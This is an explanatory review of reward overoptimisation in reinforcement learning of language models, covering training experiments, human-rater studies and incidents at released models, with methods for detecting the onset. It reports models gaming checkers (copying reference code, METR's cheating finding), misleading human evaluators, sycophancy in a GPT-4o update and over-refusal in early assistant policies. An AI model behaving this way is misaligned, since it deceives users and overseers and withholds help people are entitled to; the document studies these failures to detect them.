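In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) studied how a loss of variety before reinforcement learning affects its results. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to imitate example solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version for 400 steps of GRPO with unit tests as the checker. They tested the models on 40 programming problems. Pass@1 is the probability that a single response is correct, and pass@10 is the probability that at least one of ten is. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

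| Passes through the examples | Entropy before (nats) | Pass@1 before | Pass@10 before | Pass@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

The version with the most imitation training had the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning but performed worst after it. Aphale and Liu describe choosing the starting point with the highest pass@1 as standard practice, and developers who did so would have chosen this version. Reinforcement learning also lowered pass@10 for every version of the model.

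Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to missing learning signals. When the success rate is below 1 − 2^(−1/g), where g is the group size, more than half the groups contain only failures. For groups of eight, this threshold is 8.3 per cent. In one run of the version with the most imitation training, pass@1 fell from 8.5 per cent at step 50 to 2 per cent at step 200. At that rate, about 85 per cent of groups of eight would contain only failures. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model started with a pass@1 of at least 35 per cent, far above the threshold, and its pass@10 rose slightly in every version.

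This explains why a policy in that state can't recover easily, but not how it got there, because a group with no learning signal doesn't by itself change the policy. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, which slowly shrinks the model's weights, reduced the policy's ability, but they don't isolate either effect. Adding a KL penalty didn't fix the failing version, and neither did changing the imitation stage to keep the model's predictions less certain.

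The size of the effect is also uncertain. Tests during training used 20 responses per problem instead of 128. In those tests, the best pass@10 was 0.806 for the version with one pass of imitation and 0.481 for the version with 5.8 passes. That gap of 0.325 is far larger than the final gap of 0.044 in the table.

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, long runs often ran into trouble when responses grew until they hit the length limit. Cut-off responses contribute nothing useful, so the effective batch shrinks. When 10 to 15 per cent of responses were cut off, training typically became unstable, and performance fell and did not recover without intervention. Their starting method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours and a standard GRPO recipe after about 6,000. With their improved method, fewer than 5 per cent of responses were cut off for most of training.

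### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout a run, so they can return to one saved before a problem began. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* with a 9-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and inspects images over up to 75 rounds of tool use. The agent's reward came mainly from a language model that compared its final answer with a known one, so the checker was less exact than in most of the experiments above.

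Entropy dropped sharply, and both the reward and the score on separate test questions stopped improving. The agent increasingly repeated a narrow set of search strategies. Tang and colleagues went back to step 20, added a stronger reward for entropy, lowered the learning rate by a quarter and resumed training. Entropy eventually recovered, and five steps later the agent scored 42.3 per cent on the test questions, higher than in the original run.

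The plateau therefore probably wasn't the limit of what the agent could learn, but it is less clear how much the restart helped. The checkpoint that scored 42.3 per cent with 75 rounds of tool use scored 35.7 per cent with 50, so a change in that limit could account for some of the apparent recovery. There was also only one such restart, and it changed two training settings at once.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint doesn't always fix an unstable run. Khatri and colleagues had several runs with an algorithm called GSPO that suddenly got worse partway through. Restarting from a stable checkpoint fixed the problem for their 8-billion-parameter model, but the larger Scout model became unstable again after repeated restarts, and they found no bug that could explain it. If the training method is the cause, restarting only delays the failure.

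### New ability or more dependable ability

When a model's pass rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same ones more often. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

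and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. A large k gives credit for a correct answer even if the model rarely produces one. Suppose a benchmark has two problems:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

Training has more than quadrupled pass@1, but the model has almost lost the ability to solve the second problem, and pass@64 has nearly halved.

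In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that when many attempts were allowed, base models matched or beat versions of themselves trained with reinforcement learning. They concluded that this training mainly strengthens ways of reasoning that the base model already prefers. On this view, pretraining limits how much further training can improve a model.

The ProRL project reached the opposite conclusion the same year. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. It used a KL penalty, resets and entropy controls to keep training stable. These differences might partly explain the disagreement, since a short run on one kind of problem gives a model less opportunity to find new strategies. But the later ProRL model that Zeng and colleagues tested had levelled off,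 so even prolonged training stopped producing gains on a fixed set of problems.

In chess, few moves are legal in any position, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of each one. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the earlier policy, it would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale, leaving the moves' ranking unchanged. Squaring probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, for instance, gives 78, 20 and 2 per cent after rescaling. Shen and colleagues found that sharpening described the change only moderately well on average, and that its strength varied widely between positions.

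On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the policy already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the policy's top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the policy already favoured, while the correct one stayed outside the top three. These effects partly cancelled. With further training, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat, and sometimes fell, for models of 50 million parameters and above. Extra compute often raised pass@16 more when spent on pretraining than on reinforcement learning.

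Shen and colleagues present this as evidence that training does more than sharpen. It does support that conclusion for the ranking of moves, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' main claim. A move with a probability of 4 per cent has a 48 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so the earlier policy could already find it. An experiment would show a new ability only if the trained policy found correct moves that the earlier policy almost never produced in thousands of attempts.

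At large k, pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. The AIME, a maths competition that many of these studies use, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once. A base model's success after many attempts may therefore reflect luck as well as sound reasoning. Chess puzzles that require several correct moves in a row are harder to solve by guessing, and the flat pass@16 on them suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation.

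The 2026 results support a position between the two sides. Training mostly makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and sometimes makes a rare solution common. Whether the model also loses some solutions depends on the starting model, as the Qwen and DeepSeek coding models showed. Someone who asks a question once benefits from a higher pass@1 even if the model loses some solutions. A drop in pass@k matters more to someone who can generate many candidate programs or proofs and check them all. It also matters for further training, which can reinforce only what the policy still produces.

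### Effects on skills outside the training tasks

Even when the checker is perfect, gains on the tasks it checks may not carry over to other tasks. Tan and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on maths benchmarks outside the training set and on other subjects. The models improved steadily on the maths benchmarks, which ranged from school-level problems to competition questions, but only marginally on code generation and science questions. On logic puzzles, the larger models got worse as training continued. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that intensive training on maths can interfere with other kinds of reasoning.

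A test set drawn from the training problems would not have shown this. Such a test set can also hide a plateau within mathematics. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, accuracy on held-out problems from the training set kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped rising. Runs with larger batches avoided this early plateau.

Training on a wider range of tasks seems to help with the narrowness. Training on the 400 environments in *RLVE* raised the average score across maths, code and logic, even though the environments didn't resemble the benchmarks. When the starting model had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, the environments also raised the average by about 2 points more than a large set of maths problems did under identical training conditions. The model trained on the maths problems did about as well on the AIME but worse on code and logic.

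Training a model on a second subject need not make it much worse at the first. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on maths and code together, both scores followed smooth curves of the usual shape. The fitted ceiling for maths was 0.595, compared with 0.610 when training on maths alone, a difference within their margin of error.

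## Evidence from human raters and from released models

In most experiments so far, a stronger model or an exact program stood in for the true reward. A few research teams have instead asked people to judge the trained policies. Human judgement is closer to what developers care about, but people can be fooled too. Evidence from developers' reports on released models is less controlled, but it comes from systems that many people use.

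### Summaries that annotators came to like less

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found the rise and fall in people's judgements, two years before Gao and colleagues traced it with a gold model. Stiennon's team trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Annotators could judge such short texts fairly reliably. On a sample of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent.

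Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty to test how far they could optimise against it. Annotators compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the annotators' preference for the policy's summaries fell short of what the reward model predicted and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences.

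Each policy in this comparison came from a separate run, so the decline shows the effect of a weaker penalty and is only indirect evidence about the effect of more training steps. Gao and colleagues later found that weakening the penalty and training for more steps had much the same effect, but they measured this with a gold model, not human raters.

Reinforcement learning still helped a great deal when training stopped early enough. In the main experiment, annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries were preferred about 65 per cent of the time after correcting for length, which had accounted for about 5 points of its lead.

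The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When annotators had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an older automatic score that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with annotators on about 57 per cent of pairs written by the imitation-trained models, but on only about 50 per cent of pairs written by the reinforcement-trained policy, which is no better than chance. That policy had not been trained on ROUGE. Part of the drop may be because good summaries are harder to tell apart, but the learned reward models still agreed with annotators on 62 per cent of those pairs.

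### A chat assistant tested during training

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared snapshots of a 52-billion-parameter assistant from different points in training. Crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots at a time and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 174 Elo points means a 73 per cent chance of winning a comparison. A one-point lead in reward is supposed to mean the same, so the reward model's scores predict how far the Elo score should rise.

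The assistant improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. A significant part of this gap came from a difference between the training and test conversations rather than from overoptimisation. During training, the policy added only one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the competing snapshots wrote all the assistant's replies. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings. The rest of the gap came at least partly from the reward model's errors.

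Because human tests are slow, Bai and colleagues also tried a faster check. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised policies against one and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model scored the policy higher than the other did, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The second score can't serve as the true reward because both models learned from the same kind of annotators and, the researchers warn, may share errors. A widening gap also doesn't mean that quality has started to fall, since both scores can still be rising.

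Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it.

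The way they had collected the data made this worse. For harmful requests, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply would look like. This made it easy for the model to learn flat refusals but hard for it to learn anything better. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. When a reward combines several goals, the best point to stop a training run can therefore differ from one goal to another.

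Bai and colleagues also refreshed their reward models roughly every week with comparisons of replies from the latest policies. To test whether this helped, they trained two assistants on datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only older data, and the other also included comparisons of replies from newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixed data. This agrees with a later finding by Wolf and colleagues, who used a gold model instead of human raters.

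### When human approval is the proxy

Annotators can judge a 48-token summary well, but they struggle with a long argument or a complicated program. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied two such hard-to-judge tasks. Correct answers were available for both, but the human evaluators didn't see them.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before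 or after reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's two easiest tests, because they had observed that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests.

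Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but evaluators' approval rose in all three. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
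| Evaluator error (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False-positive rate (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the first column, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The figures also show which errors increased. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in total error is the increase in wrong approvals plus the increase in wrong rejections, and the rise in approval is the first increase minus the second. For the programs, total error rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3, so almost all the new errors were wrong approvals. For the task-specific reward, the rises were 15.6 and 6.0 points, so training increased wrong approvals by about 10.8 points and wrong rejections by about 4.8.

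Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The version from before training passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but wrong programs from before training often failed the evaluator's first test.

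Judged by correlation, the reward for programs was a good proxy for human judgement. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63) and higher than that of the exact measure of correctness (0.49). But a policy trained on a faithful copy of people's judgement will also learn what people overlook, and having more people of the same kind check the result won't reveal it.

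However, this finding is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs, which they say made the set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They concede in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their evidence is not comprehensive.

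Wen and colleagues had also trained a control model on correct labels. Its correctness improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the training algorithm worked, but it doesn't fully settle the criticism, because replacing the reward would also have removed any bug in the original one. The program experiment also used a weak checker instead of a learned reward model, so it resembles the faulty-checker experiments described earlier more than ordinary training on human preferences. The study shows that people can approve of a policy more even when it hasn't improved, but how often standard training causes this is an open question.

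### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

To show that a released model was overoptimised, we would need its true reward at several points in training, and ideally a second run that differed only in length or in reward. Companies rarely publish either. They usually report that someone noticed a problem after several simultaneous changes, and describe how they fixed it. They also can't report failures they haven't found. A developer may also pause a run for security reasons or to keep an agent contained, which is not evidence of overoptimisation.

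The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

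OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

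A small change in how the rewards are weighted can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 below an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 above it on user feedback. If user feedback has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply leads by 0.5w − 0.3(1 − w), or 0.8w − 0.3. At w = 0.35, training favours the honest reply by 0.02, and at w = 0.40 it favours the flattering one by the same amount. Over many steps, this slight change in reward moves the policy in the opposite direction.

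The model's results on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of its behaviour, mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for it. OpenAI gave the favourable measurements more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

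The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied on users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model, all of which are closely related to the new reward. A policy that has learned to please users will do well on such a test. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts, though vague, provided information that thousands more thumbs-up ratings would not have.

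The case shows that an error in a proxy reward can get past a large company's checks and reach the public. It is weak evidence about the effect of longer training, because the update changed the reward and OpenAI did not publish how sycophancy varied with the number of training steps. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a shorter run with the same rewards would have produced a less sycophantic model.

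### A habit that outlasted its reward

A later and much less serious case shows how far a reward error can spread. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, uses of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional writing style, the "Nerdy" personality, whose reward accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response of all the other modes combined.

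The remaining third of the goblin mentions appeared in modes the reward was not meant for, which The Decoder attributes to a feedback loop in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5, which used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had the "Nerdy" personality.

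Developers who find a faulty reward therefore can't assume that switching it off will remove what the policy learned, especially if they train later models on earlier models' responses. This fault was easy to trace because mentions of goblins are easy to count, although the counts compare releases, not training steps, so they don't show when the habit took hold. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, that habit could spread in the same way and be far harder to notice.

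### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

Some developers have changed their training because they expected a proxy to fail. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero only with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the developers as saying that they left out learned reward models because they had found that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process".

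The developers had also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. They found reasoning steps hard to define and judge, and they expected that using a learned model to score the steps would inevitably lead to reward hacking. Retraining that model as the policy changed would also have complicated the procedure.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy exploited the learned reward model used to train it for helpfulness. The policy got high scores without a matching improvement by human standards, and its performance on complex reasoning tasks could get worse.

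This is better evidence of overoptimisation than most companies provide, because the reasoning tasks give a measure separate from the reward. But training for helpfulness might have weakened reasoning even if the reward model made no mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that training on maths could weaken a model's performance on logic puzzles even with accurate rewards. A control run with the same prompts and a better reward model could distinguish these explanations. Reasoning is also only part of what users want, so a policy that reasons less well might still have become more helpful in conversation.

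DeepSeek used rules to reward R1-Zero because it judged that a learned reward would not remain reliable in training on that scale. The company had a strong commercial reason to use any reward that would keep improving its model, so its decision is evidence about the limits of learned rewards. This was one company's expert judgement in 2025 about the reward models available to it, and better reward models could change that judgement.

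### Tasks that are too hard for the policy

*Kevin* (2025), a report on training a model to write programs for graphics processors, describes an exploit that depends on the difficulty of the task. The model has to replace a reference implementation with its own code, but in early experiments, small models, including one of 7 billion parameters, often got the reward by reusing the reference code.

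The developers' explanation is that the small models rarely wrote a correct program, so the copies were probably the only responses with a positive reward, and training reinforced them disproportionately. Under the GRPO formula from the first section, a copy that is the only passing response in a group of 16 has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.9. If eight genuine solutions also pass, the copy's advantage is only √(7/9) ≈ 0.9, so training reinforces the same exploit more than four times as strongly when the policy can't solve the problem.

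The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this, because it could earn the reward without shortcuts more often. But this model also took shortcuts, rewriting the simple operations and leaving the computationally intensive ones, which were the point of the exercise, unchanged. The developers then gave zero reward to any response that still relied on the reference library's operations.

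This complicates the case for adding harder problems as the policy improves, because with a flawed checker, exploits make up a larger share of successes on harder problems. The report offers the explanation but doesn't test it. A test could train the same model separately on easy and hard problems, using the same flawed checker, and compare how fast the exploit spread.

### Scoring a model that cheats

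Released models can also exploit the tests that outsiders use to measure them. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. On METR's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated.

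The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A simplified example explains the spread. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if the evaluators discard them and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so it would be below, at or above 20 hours respectively.

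None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. From other benchmark results and the general trend, it believes that the model's abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

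METR tested the finished model, so its results can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the cheating or whether more training would increase it. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But the same scoring problem would arise if developers used such tests to decide whether to continue training. Suppose a policy's honest success rate stays at 30 per cent between two checkpoints while its cheating rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent of attempts. If the developers count cheats as successes, the measured success rate will rise from 40 to 70 per cent. If they count cheats as failures but detect only half of them, it will still rise from 35 to 50 per cent.

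## Detecting the exit with an independent measure of quality

The most direct way to find out whether training has left the region where the proxy reward is reliable is to save checkpoints, score them with a measure that never contributes to the reward, and look for the point where that score starts to fall while the proxy reward is still rising. The experiments with gold rewards did this, but in them the gold model was correct by definition. A developer has to find a measure that is good enough, choose the prompts, and pay for the judgements.

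### The measure

Human judgement comes closest to measuring what developers care about, but people miss errors in long arguments and complicated programs. It is also slow, so it suits a few important checkpoints better than hourly tests.

A stronger AI judge can grade thousands of responses overnight. It should come from a different model family than the training judge, because models with the same pretraining are more likely to make the same errors. Developers can compare its verdicts with those of human graders before relying on it. Mahmoud and colleagues did this in medicine and science for each of the three models on their panel. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. These scores are within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks.

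Such a comparison can go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 per cent from stronger ones. People should therefore check a sample of the gold judge's verdicts late in training as well as at the start.

An exact check is usually the best choice where one exists, provided it differs from the checker that supplies the reward. For code, developers can keep a larger set of tests out of training. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by up to 28.9 per cent after an 80-fold expansion of the tests, so the original tests had passed many faulty programs.

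Programs that match answers against a key can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct answers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. A change in the policy's formatting can therefore look like a loss of ability. Suppose a checker rejects 10 per cent of correct answers in the old format and 40 per cent in a new one. If accuracy rises from 70 to 75 per cent while the policy switches format, the measured score falls from 63 to 45 per cent.

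### The prompts

The test should use the same prompts at every checkpoint, and none of them should appear in training. Yang and colleagues found that their science training data came from ResearchQA, the benchmark they wanted to use for testing. They therefore reported results only for the 368 of its 703 validation prompts that were not in the training data. The full set showed the same trends, but slightly weaker, so including the leaked prompts would have hidden part of the decline.

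Some test prompts should also differ from those in the training set. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak training judge, the panel's score on held-out prompts similar to the training set rose a little and levelled off. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the same run peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts might have mistaken this decline for saturation.

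A decline on unfamiliar prompts alone is harder to interpret, because narrow training can weaken other skills even when the reward is accurate, as Tan and colleagues found with logic puzzles. Developers need to score familiar and unfamiliar prompts separately. If the gold score falls on both while the proxy rises, a faulty reward is the more likely explanation.

### How often to test

Yang and colleagues tested every 20 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested every 25. In CHERRL, the environment that adds a known bias to an AI judge, most shortcuts spread widely within 100 steps of onset, so a test every 100 steps could miss the whole transition.

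Because the checkpoints are on disk, developers can score them in stages. In a 600-step run, they could score every hundredth step first. If step 200 came out best, they could then score every twentieth step between 100 and 300. That takes 14 tests, compared with 30 for scoring every twentieth step of the whole run, but it finds the peak only if the curve has a single peak and the first scores are precise enough. It saves no training time, because the run has already finished. To stop a run early, developers have to test during training.

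### Two judges and four measurements

Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* experiments, in which the gold score peaked and then fell, provide a complete protocol. Every 20 steps, the training judge and the gold judge mark the same responses to benchmark questions, using criteria that play no part in training. The researchers track four quantities:

- the gold score, their best estimate of quality
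- the proxy-gold gap, which is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's
- the share of overclaimed criteria, those that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects
- the full-rubric reward on the training prompts, which shows whether a remedy is merely slowing down learning

The overclaimed share adds information because the gap is a net figure. For simple pass rates,

gap = overclaimed share − underclaimed share

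where underclaimed criteria are those that only the gold judge accepts. At step 600 of the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the gap of 39.0 points consisted of 41.5 points of overclaiming minus 2.5 of underclaiming. If the judges had each accepted 20 per cent of criteria that the other rejected, the gap would have been zero despite a great deal of disagreement.

The reward on training prompts did not help detect the decline. Over steps 400 to 600, it averaged 98.0 per cent in the ordinary run and 97.6 per cent in the run with half the criteria dropped, even though the ordinary run had the lower gold score.

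Yang and colleagues deliberately don't interpret the size of the gap between the proxy and gold scores, because it depends on how strict the gold judge is. A strict judge produces a large gap at the first checkpoint, before any training, and a lenient one can produce a small gap late in a run that has damaged the model. But as explained earlier, a constant bias in the judge can't make the gold score fall while the proxy rises.

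A widening gap isn't enough to show harm either. In the earlier example of independent noise, the gap kept widening while quality kept improving, so stopping at a fixed gap would have ended training while it was still helping. A sustained fall in the gold score is the sign to look for. Because the gold judge's bias may change with the policy's style, someone should also read responses from before and after the score started to fall.

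### A rule for dating the onset

Two people looking at the same noisy curves may disagree about where they part. For CHERRL, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that anyone can apply to the same data and get the same step. It combines two signals:

- The reward gap is the average training reward minus the average clean score, which comes from the judge without the added bias.
- Shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring responses that contain the shortcut. A response counts as high-scoring if its training reward is at least 0.99, and the rule ignores any step with fewer than 20 such responses.

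The researchers average each signal over a five-step window, then look for the first step at which the gap and the prevalence both reach their thresholds. Requiring both reduces false alarms, because a gap could have some other cause and a phrase could also be common in good responses.

Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so the rule uses three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent). Each of the 12 pairs gives a candidate onset. The most frequent candidate becomes the official onset, with ties going to the earlier step, and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

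The table applies the rule to an invented run in which both signals rise steadily. The brackets show the step at which each signal reaches its threshold, and each cell gives the later of the two steps.

| Gap threshold | Prevalence 15% (step 90) | 20% (step 105) | 25% (step 110) | 30% (step 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (step 100) | 100 | 105 | 110 | 125 |
| 0.10 (step 110) | 110 | 110 | 110 | 125 |
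| 0.12 (step 130) | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

Steps 110 and 130 each occur four times, so the onset is step 110, with an interval from 100 to 130.

A narrower interval indicates a more abrupt change. When CHERRL's judge favoured particular words on HealthBench, the onset was step 91 and the interval ended at step 95. For the layout bias on VerInstruct, the onset was step 301 and the interval extended to step 443, so reporting only the onset step for that run would greatly overstate the precision of the data.

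Five of the researchers also labelled 120 responses from before, around and after the onsets without knowing which were which. All five agreed on 71 per cent of the responses, and at least three agreed on each of the rest. This is good evidence that people can recognise the shortcuts consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule picks the right step.

The rule also doesn't require the clean score to fall. It identifies when exploitation becomes noticeable, and quality could still be improving at that point. To identify when overoptimisation begins, a developer would need a third condition, that the gold score falls.

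Outside an artificial environment, nobody has a clean score or a list of the shortcuts. Instead of the reward gap, a developer could use the growth in the proxy-gold gap since the start of training. They could also measure prevalence by searching for a habit that someone has already noticed, but for an unknown habit they can measure only the proxy-gold gap.

### The ratio between checkpoints

The trust-region ratio is the gain in true reward divided by the gain in proxy reward. Developers can calculate it for each stretch of training by using the gold score in place of the true reward. The scores below are invented.

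| Stretch of training | Change in proxy | Change in gold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 to 2 | +10 | +6 | 0.6 |
| Checkpoint 2 to 3 | +5 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Checkpoint 1 to 3 | +15 | +4 | 0.27 |

The gold score rose by 0.6 points for each point of proxy reward between the first two checkpoints, then fell by 0.4 points for each point between the next two. The developer should return to checkpoint 2 or to one shortly before or after it. The ratio should cover only recent training. Measured from the start, as in the last row, it is still positive because the early gains outweigh the later loss.

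If the ratio fell from 0.6 to 0.2, quality would still be rising, so training could continue. But the fall would be a reason to test more often, and perhaps to tighten the divergence budget, just as a numerical optimiser takes smaller steps when its predictions get worse.

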